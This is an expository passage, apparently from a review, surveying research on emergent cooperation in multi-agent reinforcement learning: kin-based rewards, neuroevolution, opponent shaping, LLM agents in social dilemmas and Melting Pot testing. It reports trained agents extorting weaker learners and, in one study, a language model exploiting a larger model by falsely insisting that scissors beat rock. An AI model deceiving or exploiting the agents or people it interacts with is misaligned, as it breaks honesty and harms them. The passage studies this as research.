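Wang and colleagues selected their shared reward networks on a group's score. Other researchers have looked for cooperation without using a group score. Some let a population grow where its returns are high, and some reward agents for the success of other agents that share their genes. In a few simulated worlds, agents eat, breed and die, and nobody computes a score.

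### Species spread over islands

*Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Perolat and colleagues, 2019) tied the size of a population to its earnings, as Thomas Malthus did in 1798 for preindustrial societies. In the paper, an island is one copy of a game, and a species is a set of agents that share a policy network. After each episode, the algorithm trains each species' network on the experience of all its members, on every island, and shifts members towards the islands where they earned most.

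To do this, a species keeps a weight w_i for each island i. The chance μ_i that a member goes there next is e^(w_i) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all islands. If φ_i is the average return of the species' members on the island, the update works out as

Δw_i = α μ_i (f_i − f̄), where f_i = φ_i − η log μ_i

Here α sets the speed and f̄ is the average of f over the islands, weighted by μ. The term with η is largest for islands the species rarely visits, so it keeps some members on poor islands. Suppose we leave that term out, and a species sends 60% of its members to an island where they earn 10 and 40% to one where they earn 5. The average is 8, so the weight on the first island rises by 0.6 × 2α = 1.2α and the weight on the second falls by the same amount. Above-average returns lead to growth, much as they do under the replicator equation.

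However, each species keeps a fixed total number of members to limit computation, so growth on one island means decline on another. Leibo and colleagues describe the process as a model of migration. An exploiting species therefore can't replace the one it exploits, though it can crowd onto the same islands and its victims can move away.

### Clams and herbivores

Leibo and colleagues tried the method on two games, and only one version of one of them is a social dilemma.

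In Clamity, agents start as free-swimming larvae. At any moment they can settle and grow a shell, which filters food for the rest of the 250-step episode. The richest spots lie more than ten steps away. A lone learner gets one more step of food if it settles one step sooner, so it learns to settle at once and never finds the richest spots. When many larvae start together, they can get more food by swimming away from the crowd, because shells that touch filter nothing. Some of these larvae reach the rich spots.

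The researchers tested each species by placing one member alone on an island. Species trained with changing populations went straight to the rich spots. Learners trained alone did not, and a curiosity bonus led them there only occasionally. A fixed population of 32, about the size the best islands had reached, found the spots less consistently and later went back to settling immediately. Clamity tests exploration and is not a social dilemma, because a larva that swims away from the others benefits both itself and them.

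In Allelopathy, two types of shrub suppress each other's growth. Animals earn more for each additional shrub of the same type they eat, but their reward drops to 1 when they switch types. An animal that eats only one type also clears space for the other. In the unbiased version, both types are equally common, so specialising benefits both the animal and those with the opposite diet, and there is no social dilemma.

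In the biased version, type A shrubs are much more common but yield a reward of at most 8 each, while type B shrubs yield up to 250. Leibo and colleagues call this version a social dilemma because A and B specialists both do better when the other is around, but B specialists are clearly better off, so each animal would rather leave type A to someone else.

In both versions, 960 agents divided into four species earned more, in total and per head, than 960 agents of a single species. A single species has to fit both diets into one network and learn when to use each. But the reported returns are for whole islands, so they don't show how A specialists fared compared with B specialists. The results are also better evidence of division of labour than of altruism, since an animal that eats type A feeds itself by the same act that helps its neighbours.

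### A reward that counts relatives

Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, changed the reward itself. Each agent has a genotype, a list of numbers that stand for genes, and the similarity h of two agents is the share of positions at which their lists match. An agent's inclusive reward is its own payoff plus everyone else's, weighted by similarity:

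r*_i = r_i + Σ h_ij r_j, summed over all other agents j

In their example, two players with genotypes 1111 and 1110 have a similarity of 3/4. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier (3, 0, 4 and 1), the row player's inclusive rewards are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 + ¾ × 3 = 5.25 | 0 + ¾ × 4 = 3 |
| **Defect** | 4 + ¾ × 0 = 4 | 1 + ¾ × 1 = 1.75 |

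Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does. If cooperating lowers a player's own reward by c and raises the other player's by b, it changes the inclusive reward by hb − c. It therefore increases the inclusive reward when the similarity h exceeds c/b, which is Hamilton's rule with similarity in place of relatedness. In the table b is 3 and c is 1, so cooperating is better when similarity is above one third.

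Rosseau and colleagues tested this with simple learners that keep a running estimate of what each action earns and consider only the immediate reward. One network had 64 agents, one for every possible genotype of six genes with two variants each. Every agent played every other, and itself. It could tell its opponents apart but could not see their genotypes, so it had to learn from its rewards whom to help. Agents came to cooperate with opponents whose similarity was above c/b and to defect against the rest, whereas with ordinary rewards they all defected. For example, if the benefit is twice the cost, the rule predicts that an agent will cooperate with the 22 agents (including itself) that share at least four of its genes, be indifferent to the 20 that share three, and defect against the other 22.

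In a second experiment, agents could not tell opponents apart, so each used one strategy against all of them. The network had eight communities of eight clones, and agents had nine links on average. Cooperation was more common when fewer links led outside the community, because agents were then more similar to their neighbours. If links ignored community, an agent's average similarity to its neighbours would be 0.49, and cooperating would be worthwhile once b was about twice c. If an agent had links to all seven of its clones and only two outsiders, the average would be 0.87, and b would need to be only 1.15 times c. Some cooperation also appeared with ordinary rewards, but less.

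The agreement with Hamilton's rule is weaker evidence about evolution than it looks, because the reward already contains the rule. The experiment mainly shows that the learners found the best response to that reward. In the Lausanne robots, by contrast, sharing spread because it left more copies of itself.

Similarity also differs from relatedness. With two variants per gene, two genotypes drawn at random match at half their positions on average. Their similarity is then 1/2, but their relatedness is 0 because they are no more alike than expected by chance. If b is more than twice c, the inclusive reward makes agents cooperate with an average stranger, even though selection in a randomly mixed population would favour defectors.

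### Rewards for living copies

*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) had earlier used a gene-based reward in a world where agents are born and die. At every step, an agent earns a reward for each living agent, itself included, equal to the share of genes the two have in common. When it dies, it receives a final reward for the copies of its genes that will live on, with later steps counting for less. The program estimates this final reward from the expected rewards of surviving relatives.

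Five founders, each with a single, different gene, started on a 50-by-50 grid. An agent needed one unit of food per step and had a child with the same gene once it had stored enough food. It could also attack its neighbours, and killing one gave it half of the victim's food.

Training went through four stages. Agents first learned to survive and to attack anyone they met. In the second stage, they got better at finding food and began to reproduce. They then met relatives more often, and violence within families peaked. In the third stage, they learned to spare their kin, and lifespans became the longest of the run. In the fourth, agents past breeding age let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed their food on. When the researchers blocked attacks within one family at this stage, the family ended up smaller, whereas blocking them earlier had made it larger.

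So the agents cooperated within families and exploited outsiders. Recognising kin also made a single gene take over faster, because members of a large family meet friendly relatives more often than they meet enemies.

In a harder version, agents had 32 genes and two parents, so kinship could take any of 33 values. Training again improved the survival of the founders' genes. Rosseau and colleagues doubt that this shows anything beyond team play. They want to see one agent cooperate with two others that are enemies of each other. They propose a larger world in which to look for such cases, but have run only the network games.

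Kin preference did not evolve in either study, although both use biological terms. An agent's genes determined whose success it was rewarded for, and it learned how to act through reinforcement learning. Abrantes and colleagues say that their reward is "given by God" and possible only in a simulation.

### Kin care that nobody rewarded

Kin preference did evolve in *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, 2024). Up to 2,500 agents with small neural networks lived on a 100-by-100 grid with regrowing plants. They had no reward or fitness score and learned nothing during their lives. An agent used energy to live and act, gained 20 units from a plant and died when it ran out. With 85 units or more, it could use 30 to produce a child, which inherited its network with small random changes. It could also give a plant's worth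 of energy to the agent in front of it. Agents could see which others were infants and which were their own children.

The researchers made infancy harder by reducing the energy infants got from food, or by making their attempts to eat or move fail more often. In runs where being fed lengthened an infant's life more, agents fed one another more. They also directed more of the feeding at their own children than chance encounters would explain. The benefit of being fed accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the amount of feeding (on a logarithmic scale).

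In two further experiments, hiding from agents which others were their own children weakened the pattern, and placing newborns at random, away from their parents, weakened it considerably more. Staying close to relatives therefore mattered more than recognising them, as in the community networks. Feeding one's own young is probably the easiest form of altruism to evolve, because the child inherits almost all of its parent's network. The experiments did not test help for more distant relatives.

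Restraint towards a shared resource is harder to get. In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023), a population of this kind grew until it had nearly wiped out its food, and agents then foraged more sustainably. But agents that held back when alone ate more when others were in view. That makes sense in a commons, where an agent gains nothing by leaving food that a neighbour will eat.

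A population can also ruin its resources without a social dilemma. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, simulated worlds with over 60,000 neural agents and a fixed total of biomass, which agents need to reproduce. In one typical run, agents without a compass strayed from the water onto dry land and died, gaining nothing and taking their biomass with them. The rest ran short of biomass and died out after about 185,000 steps. The study measured foraging and predation, not cooperation.

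### Copying before or after the theft

In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) built a social dilemma into a population of 16,384 short machine-code programs, which have no neural networks. Programs meet in pairs and reproduce by overwriting their partner with their own code. Every instruction uses energy, and a program with more energy runs faster. One instruction steals energy from the partner but destroys a fifth of what it takes. Stealing stayed rare, even with random partners and no memory of past meetings. In a variant that made theft easier to evolve, thieves averaged 17% to 21% of the population, whether theft destroyed three quarters of the stolen energy or a twentieth.

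A simpler model suggests why the order of events matters. Cooperators and defectors meet at random, and the agent with more energy is more likely to copy itself onto the other. If they play before copying, defectors take over because they have just gained energy at their partner's expense. If copying comes first, both agents are the same type when they play, which creates assortment even though they met at random. Two cooperators then gain 2 each and two defectors lose 0.5 each, so cooperation takes over.

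Cooperation means little here beyond not stealing, since a program that never steals still erases its partner.

### When an agent can fake kinship

Recognising kin protects cooperators only while the sign of kinship is reliable. Greenbeard genes, whose bearers recognise one another by a visible marker, have the same weakness. *Green beards in the light of indirect genetic effects* points out that a mutant showing the marker without helping does better than a bearer that helps. *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* calls this a "falsebeard" gene and predicts that marker-based altruism will be short-lived for that reason.

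The experiments with gene-based rewards leave this out, because the simulator calculates kinship from the true genotypes. Suppose it instead used the genes an agent displays, and an impostor with none of its partner's four genes displayed three of them. The impostor is rewarded only for its own payoff, so it defects and gets 4. The partner gets a payoff of 0 if it cooperates, but its inclusive reward in the table above is 3, compared with 1.75 for defecting. More learning would not help the partner, because its reward counts most of the impostor's gain as its own.

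An evolved preference could adapt to impostors. If impostors took food meant for children in the world of Taylor-Davies and colleagues, parents that fed them would leave fewer surviving young. Selection should then weaken the response to the marker, as it slowly weakened the robots' attraction to misleading blue lights. Birthplace would also give some protection, since an impostor would have to be near the parent as well as look like a child. Nobody seems to have tried this with neural agents.

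Kin recognition can also be too strict. In *Suicidal selection*, a study of self-copying programs that can die to help their kin, cheats collect the benefit if programs with many genetic differences count as kin. But if only near-identical programs count, mutants that carry the altruistic gene get no help, and the gene fails to spread.

Agents that help only their family can also be mistaken for agents that help everyone. *Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to simulate hunter-gatherers that could share food, rob one another and have children. Each agent's instructions gave it a moral type, which its children inherited. When food was plentiful and types were visible, agents that cared only for family survived to the end in six of eight runs, partly by free-riding on those that helped everyone. They survived in none of the four runs with scarce food. When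 types were hidden, other agents mistook care for family for general helpfulness until they noticed who received it. Under this condition, family-only agents survived in two of four runs and unconditional helpers in all four. Each run began with only eight agents, so these differences are only suggestive.

Living among one's own copies may protect against cheats better than a marker that is hard to fake. Social amoebae recognise one another by matching proteins, and cells with a broken version of one recognition gene cheat when mixed with normal cells. *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum* suggests that selection removes these mutants when they develop among their own clones, because they then produce few spores.

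## Selfish learners trained against a varied pool of partners

Cooperation can also emerge among agents that have no kin to favour and are not selected for their group's success. Each agent learns from its own payoff, and whether it learns to cooperate depends on the range of partners it trains with. Two reinforcement learners that train only with each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma usually end up defecting. Like Axelrod's random strategies, they hardly respond to each other at first, so defecting earns each of them more. Once both defect, neither meets a partner that makes cooperation worthwhile.

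Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, starts from the observation that a learner who plays half its games against a constant defector and half against tit-for-tat learns to match its partner's behavior. But learners trained together soon all behave alike, so the variety of partners has to come from another source.

### Partners with random preferences

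Baker created the variety by changing the agents' rewards from one game to the next. Before each training game, the program sorts the agents into random groups and gives each agent random weights, adding up to 1, for its own payoff and those of its group members. In Baker's prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 2 and raises its partner's by 4. An agent with a weight of 0.6 on its own payoff and 0.4 on its partner's loses 1.2 by cooperating and gains 1.6, so it should cooperate. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it loses 1.8 and gains 0.4, so it should defect.

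Agents see these weights only with random noise added, and some agents get much more noise than others. An agent that can't tell whether its partner is a friend has to judge by what the partner does. Baker tested the trained agents in the original game, without reward sharing.

Agents trained in the ordinary way always defected. Those trained with random preferences cooperated with each other, and they defected more often against a constant defector than against a constant cooperator. This worked only when the agents had different information. They defected when Baker gave both players the same noisy information. When their noise levels were equal but their errors differed, they cooperated with each other, but often with a constant defector too. Replacing agents with older versions of themselves 10% of the time also helped.

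In a version with three agents, two played in each round while the third watched. Baker kept one agent out until the last round, then paired it with a program that had always cooperated or always defected with the others. The agent usually did to the program what it had seen the program do to the others, which biologists call indirect reciprocity. Agents responded to reputation less reliably over longer stretches. They favoured an earlier partner over a known defector only if they had trained with noisy information and many older versions, and even then imperfectly.

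Random preferences also led agents to form teams, sometimes at an outsider's expense. In a survival game with enough food for two of three agents, a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode, because the other two mostly kept it away from the food. In Cleanup and Harvest, groups trained this way earned high total rewards, but uncertainty about preferences made no difference. Training with shared rewards was apparently enough to achieve this, so those two results provide little evidence about reciprocity.

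### Shaping what a partner learns

Baker's agents had shared rewards during training, but opponent shaping can work with purely selfish agents. An ordinary (or "naive") learner treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment. But the partner is learning too, so an agent's behaviour now affects how the partner will behave later. A shaper accounts for this and acts to steer what its partner learns.

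The best-known early method is LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Jakob Foerster and co-workers published in 2018. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two agents' network weights and J₁ the first agent's expected return. A naive learner changes θ₁ so as to raise J₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent changes θ₁ so as to raise

J₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the step the partner is about to take to improve its own return. That step depends on θ₁, since the partner learns from games against the first agent. Punishing defection can therefore pay, because it makes the partner's next step more cooperative. Two LOLA agents can learn tit-for-tat in this way. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, list the drawbacks: the agent must know its partner's learning rule, the calculation is noisy, and it looks only one update ahead.

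Later methods treat the partner's learning as part of the game. In M-FOS (model-free opponent shaping), the shaper plays a long series of episodes against a partner that updates after each one. The shaper updates only at the end of the series, using its total reward. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) simplified the design to one network whose memory carries over between episodes. In grid worlds with long episodes, shaping tended to produce more cooperative outcomes than naive learning.

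In all these methods, the researcher either assumes how the partner learns or decides in advance which agent is the slow shaper and which is the fast, naive learner.

### Half learners, half random strategies

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, did without both. Their agents play a prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds, with these payoffs:

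| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A learning agent plays half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy is a randomly drawn memory-one strategy, which has one probability of cooperating in the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent isn't told what kind of partner it has and must infer this from the moves so far.

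The fixed strategies do little to reward cooperation. Cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 2. Under the rule Wolfe and Plotkin used, cooperation therefore gives the learner a higher payoff only if the partner's probability of cooperating is more than 0.5 higher after the learner cooperates than after it defects. Among random strategies that react only to the other player's last move, one in eight meets that condition. The strategies in the pool can also depend on their own last move, so the share may differ, but defection is probably the best reply to most of them.

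Weis and colleagues used two learning algorithms. One was A2C (advantage actor-critic), a standard method that makes a move more likely if it led to more reward than expected. The other, which they call predictive policy improvement, trains a network to predict everything that happens in a game, including the agent's own moves. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and then adjusts its predicted behaviour:

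π(a | x) ∝ p(a | x) · exp(β Q(x, a))

Here x is the game so far, p(a | x) is the predicted chance that the agent makes move a, Q is the average return in the simulations, and β is 0.01. If cooperating returns 10 points more on average than defecting in the simulations, the odds of cooperating rise by only about 10%. The agent then retrains on the games it has played, so small shifts can add up over 30 rounds of training.

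With both algorithms, learners came to cooperate with one another. Weis and colleagues then tested two variants of the training. The first removed the fixed strategies. The second kept them but told the agent at the start of each game who its partner was, giving it either the fixed strategy's five probabilities or a signal that the partner was a learner. Both variants ended in mutual defection.

The second result is more surprising because the agents met exactly the same mixture of partners. An agent that knows it is facing a learner can develop separate behaviour for those games, which puts it in much the same position as an agent that trains only with learners. The first comparison is harder to interpret for the predictive algorithm, because removing the pool also changed its initial practice. The algorithm normally begins with 200,000 practice games between random strategies, which Weis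 and colleagues replaced with random moves. The A2C agents had no such practice games, and they also defected without the pool.

### How extortion turned into cooperation

To find out why the mixed pool worked, Weis and colleagues first trained an agent against random fixed strategies only. Within a single game, the agent inferred its partner's strategy and switched to the best reply, without any change to its weights. This resembles in-context learning, in which language models pick up a task from examples in a prompt.

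They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it by making cooperation the frozen agent's best reply while cooperating less itself. The new agent earned about 0.9 per round with the predictive algorithm and about 1.25 with A2C. When one player averages 1.25 in this game, its partner averages at most 0.5, although both could have earned 1. The frozen agent had the same weakness as Press and Dyson's simulated partner.

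Finally, they trained two of the extorting agents against each other. Extortioners with fixed strategies end up in mutual defection, but these agents also adapted to their partners, so each pushed the other to cooperate more. Cooperation rose within each game, and the weight updates then reinforced it. With the predictive algorithm, the pairs settled on cooperation. The A2C pairs also moved towards it, but in some of the five runs they later fell back to defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

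In the mixed pool, all of this happens together. An agent that stopped adapting would lose points against the fixed strategies, so it keeps adapting, which lets other learners extort it. Early in training, two learners try to extort each other at the start of a game, and cooperation then rises. The same agents mostly defect against fixed strategies that do not behave like tit-for-tat. The explanation comes from earlier work by Alexander Meulemans and co-workers, who assigned the roles of naive learner and shaper by hand.

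Labels may also destroy cooperation for another reason. Baker cites a 1982 result by David Kreps and others, who showed that selfish players may cooperate for much of a prisoner's dilemma of known length if each thinks the other might be playing tit-for-tat. Labels would remove that doubt and bring back defection. The experiment with two extorting agents is evidence against this being the full explanation, because the predictive agents still came to cooperate even though it included no fixed strategies. Both mechanisms could operate in the mixed pool.

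The known length of the game could become a problem with better learners. If both players know which round is the last, defecting in it is safe, which makes defecting in the round before safe as well, and so on back to the start. Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end, but a more capable agent might learn to defect in the last round and then in earlier ones. Weis and colleagues prove that the predictive algorithm has stable resting points, but not that those points are cooperative.

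The evidence for COALA-PG, the algorithm from Meulemans's earlier work, is also mixed. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) reports that it shaped naive learners as expected but failed the test in a mixed pool, scoring 0.035 against a target of at least 0.5. No similar check of the newer experiment seems to exist yet.

### Language models that learn to defect

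Language models are trained on a great deal of text about cooperation, and they often cooperate before any special training. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether this cooperation survives reinforcement learning. They used small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each model played ten-round games against itself and was trained on its own payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. The prompts labelled the moves A and B to make the game harder to recognise. All the models' payoffs started above the level for mutual defection and drifted down to it during training.

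The same happened in Trust-and-Split, a game with conversation in which two players divide ten coins. Each player secretly holds rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each sends one message, then both say how many coins they want. If the requests total more than ten, the program divides the coins in proportion to them. Over many rounds, each player averages 50 points per round if the player with the winning hand always takes everything, but only 27.5 if both always ask for all ten coins and get five each. The trained models told each other the truth about their hands but still asked for all ten coins.

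Piche and colleagues then used Advantage Alignment, a shaping method cheap enough for language models. An advantage, A, measures how much better a move turned out than expected. Ordinary training strengthens agent 1's move in round t in proportion to its own advantage, A¹ₜ. Advantage Alignment uses this instead:

A¹ₜ + βγ A²ₜ · Σ γ^(t−k) A¹ₖ, summed over all earlier rounds k

The sum measures how well agent 1 has been doing, with recent rounds counting most, and β sets the strength of the extra term. The term strengthens moves that help agent 2 when agent 1 has done well, and moves that hurt agent 2 when agent 1 has done badly. Reciprocity is therefore built into the learning rule, whereas Weis and colleagues' agents had to learn it. The agent needs access to its partner's advantages during training but not afterward.

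The table gives average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split. The cooperators are models trained on the sum of both players' rewards, and the defectors are models trained only on their own rewards.

| Pairing | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Two defectors | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Two cooperators | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator and defector | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 41.6 | 41.6 |
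| Advantage Alignment agent and defector | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Unconditional cooperators do best among themselves and worst with a defector. The Advantage Alignment agents give up some of the joint reward, partly because two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, but they lose little to defectors and exploit cooperators to some extent.

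These agents played half their training games against older versions of themselves. When Piche and colleagues kept the older versions but removed the extra term, every run ended in greedy play, and the average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 2.96 to 1. So not every kind of variety in partners is enough to produce cooperation. Past versions of an agent that is learning to defect are mostly defectors, while the random strategies in the mixed pool include some that reward cooperation and many that do not.

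Piche and colleagues also trained new selfish models against frozen partners. One partner was OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the new model began to exploit it, sometimes by insisting that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. The larger model accepted this argument. Against frozen Advantage Alignment agents, the new models learned to cooperate because no other strategy gave them a higher reward.

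It is unclear how widely the method works. All the successful runs used one model family, Qwen 2.5. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on another model, Olmo 3, all three runs broke down into malformed text. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* also reports failing to reproduce the original small-network version in the prisoner's dilemma, in all three runs under each of two payoff scales.

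### The same method can exploit or help

Garcia Segura and colleagues built a shaper, ShapeLLM, from Gemma 2, a language model with two billion parameters. Its partner was the same model trained as a naive learner. The two played series of five 20-round episodes. The partner saw only the previous round's moves and updated after every episode. The shaper also saw a running count of all outcomes in the series and updated only when the series ended. The prisoner's dilemma had the payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1.

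| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays the shaper 6 | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

(In chicken, the worst result comes when neither player gives way. In the stag hunt, both players do best by cooperating, but cooperating alone is risky.)

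The partner in the first row got only 0.10, though it could have had at least 1 by always defecting. Even under the extortion that Press and Dyson described, a partner does better by cooperating. This shaper instead kept up just enough cooperation during training to make its partner cooperate, then slowly withdrew it. This exploited the way the partner learned, and a partner that kept training for long enough should eventually learn that defecting scores higher. The shaper's advantage in this game did not come from its extra information. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave a naive learner a count of the current episode's outcomes, both players still ended up with 1.

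The last two rows come from the same algorithm. In those games the shaper does best when both players cooperate, so it steers its partner towards cooperation and the partner gains too. A shaper's effect on others therefore depends on its payoffs, which favour exploitation in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

### Reciprocators and the problem of weaker partners

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, object to shaping as a route to cooperation because shapers cooperate with their equals but exploit agents that have simpler learning rules or less computing power. This could widen existing gaps in resources. The objection also applies to the mixed pool. Weis and colleagues' agents learn to cooperate with partners that can retaliate, but the best reply to a partner that always cooperates is still to defect.

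Zhou, Hong and Kao's alternative is an agent called a Reciprocator, which gets an internal reward for returning favours and injuries. It estimates how much each of its partner's actions raised or lowered its own expected return, compared with what the partner usually does. It keeps a running balance of the influence it has received minus the influence it has exerted. At each step, its internal reward is

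balance × effect of its own action on the partner's expected return

With a balance of +3, an action that raises the partner's expected return by 2 brings a bonus of 6, and one that lowers it by 2 brings a penalty of 6. With a balance of −3, the signs reverse. Each repayment moves the balance back towards zero, so punishment does not go on forever.

The table shows average scores in a prisoner's dilemma for the agent named on the left. Scores near −1 indicate mutual cooperation, and scores near −2 indicate mutual defection.

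| | With Reciprocator | With naive learner | With M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reciprocator** | −1.06 | −1.03 | −1.06 |
| **Naive learner** | −1.06 | −1.98 | −1.88 |
| **M-FOS** | −0.98 | −0.65 | −1.01 |

M-FOS gains a great deal from playing against a naive learner, which does hardly better than it would under mutual defection. The Reciprocator brings the same learner to nearly full cooperation and barely exploits it. When the two play each other, the Reciprocator scores slightly lower than M-FOS.

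The Reciprocator's cooperation is not entirely stable. When the researchers used sampled games instead of exact calculations, the naive partner sometimes became so predictable that the internal reward faded. The Reciprocator then began to exploit the partner, the partner defected more, and the internal reward returned and restored cooperation, until the cycle started again. Reciprocators also need to see everyone's rewards, and their designers set the weight of the internal reward by hand. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* reports that the formula as published failed to shape a partner in all eight runs, while the code that the researchers released succeeded in all eight.

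The Reciprocator addresses the objection by changing the agent's reward, much as inequity aversion does, so it does not show that purely selfish shapers will avoid exploiting weaker partners.

### More than two players

Nearly all of these results come from two-player games, where an agent can attribute a bad result to its only opponent and any punishment falls on that opponent. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends Advantage Alignment to larger groups by summing the extra term over all the other players. But the part of the term that tracks the agent's past performance is the same for each of them, so if one player exploits the agent, the formula reinforces moves that hurt everyone else, including those who cooperated.

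In *Leading the Pack*, Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) tested shapers in games with three to five players. With three players, a single shaper raised the group's total reward compared with naive learning in most games, though often by exploiting the others. The advantage shrank as groups grew, and in the larger groups shaping was often no better than naive learning.

Souly and colleagues also put several shapers into one group and trained them by evolution, copying whole teams of shapers according to their success and never mixing teams. In the prisoner's dilemma, total reward was highest when about a third of the players were shapers and fell when shapers were a majority. They attribute the fall to shapers exploiting the few naive learners left. That can't have served the shapers very well either, yet selecting whole teams did not lead them to full cooperation. In this game, cooperating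 lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises every other player's by 2. In a group of five, four shapers that defect while the naive learner cooperates each earn 2 more than under mutual defection, whereas each would earn 7 more than under mutual defection if everyone cooperated.

Difficulty also depends on what fraction of the group must cooperate. In one of the other games, a shared resource survives only if at least three players hold back, whether the group has four players or five. Players who choose at random succeed 31% of the time in the group of four and 50% of the time in the group of five, so the larger group has the easier task.

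A large population is less of an obstacle to cooperation if its members meet in pairs. Wolfe and Plotkin's 2,500 learners could reach cooperation because each responded separately to every partner, and mutual extortion might also be possible in a large population for the same reason. Cleanup is harder because an agent that stops cleaning to punish one free-rider also deprives the other three players of apples. To punish only the free-rider, the agent has to fine it, which reduces the agent's own reward.

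## Trained populations tested with unfamiliar partners

Researchers scored most of the populations described so far while the agents played among themselves. Agents that score well this way may have no defence against a newcomer that defects, and they may exploit outsiders themselves. Researchers at DeepMind built Melting Pot to test for these weaknesses by having trained agents play with partners they have never met. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced the test suite with 21 games and about 85 test scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios.

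### Residents and visitors

A researcher can train a population on one of the games in any way and for any length of time. In the test, agents from this population (the focal population) fill some of the places in the game, and held-out agents (the background population) fill the rest. No agent learns during the test. The score is the average return of the focal players only.

Leibo and colleagues made the background agents by rewarding particular behaviours during training and, where necessary, linking several behaviours with simple rules. For example, one of their agents in Cleanup cleans the river only while another player is cleaning.

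In a resident scenario, the focal players are in the majority, so the score measures how well their cooperation survives a few strangers. In a visitor scenario, they are in the minority and have to adapt to their hosts. A third type of scenario fills every place with copies of a single focal agent. This exposes free-riders, because nobody cleans in Cleanup when every player is a copy of a free-rider.

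### A prisoner's dilemma among strangers

In one of the games, eight players walk around a map picking up "cooperate" and "defect" tokens. When one player hits another with a beam, the two play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The mix of tokens a player holds determines its move, so three cooperate tokens and one defect token count as three-quarters cooperative. The player with the lower payoff leaves for 200 of the game's 1,000 steps. If the payoffs are equal, the player that was hit leaves.

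Leibo and colleagues trained two populations on this game with the same learning algorithm, A3C. The selfish agents learned from their own rewards, and the prosocial agents learned from the average reward of all players. The table gives a focal player's average return.

| Players | Selfish | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|
| Eight focal players | 7.1 | 20.0 |
| Six focal players and two defectors | 7.4 | 6.3 |
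| One focal player and seven unconditional cooperators | 30.9 | 5.7 |
| One focal player and seven that defect for good after two defections | 52.3 | 8.7 |

The prosocial agents earned almost three times as much as the selfish ones when playing among themselves. Playing with two defectors cut the prosocial agents' return by more than two thirds. The same defectors did not reduce the selfish agents' return, because those agents were not cooperating in the first place.

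The selfish agents did best when visiting cooperators. A visitor that defects against a cooperator gets 4, stays in the game and keeps its tokens, so it can go on to the next host. Leibo and colleagues describe exploiting the hosts as the rational objective in the scenario with unconditional cooperators, so a high score there indicates successful exploitation. The prosocial visitor did surprisingly badly among the same hosts. One possible reason is that a cooperator hit by another cooperator has to leave the game, even though both earned 3.

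Across all seven test scenarios for this game, the selfish population averages 21.4 and the prosocial population 9.4, so a ranking by average score would put the less cooperative population well ahead.

### Prosocial agents in Cleanup and Harvest

For agents trained with another algorithm, V-MPO, the same comparison of returns came out differently in Melting Pot's seven-player Cleanup and in its sixteen-player open version of Harvest.

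| Game and players | Selfish | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup: seven focal players | 0.0 | 188.6 |
| Cleanup: four focal players and three free-riders | 0.0 | 28.4 |
| Cleanup: three focal players and four that clean and rarely eat | 280.5 | 354.5 |
| Harvest: sixteen focal players | 16.3 | 65.7 |
| Harvest: fourteen focal players and two overpickers | 16.2 | 24.5 |
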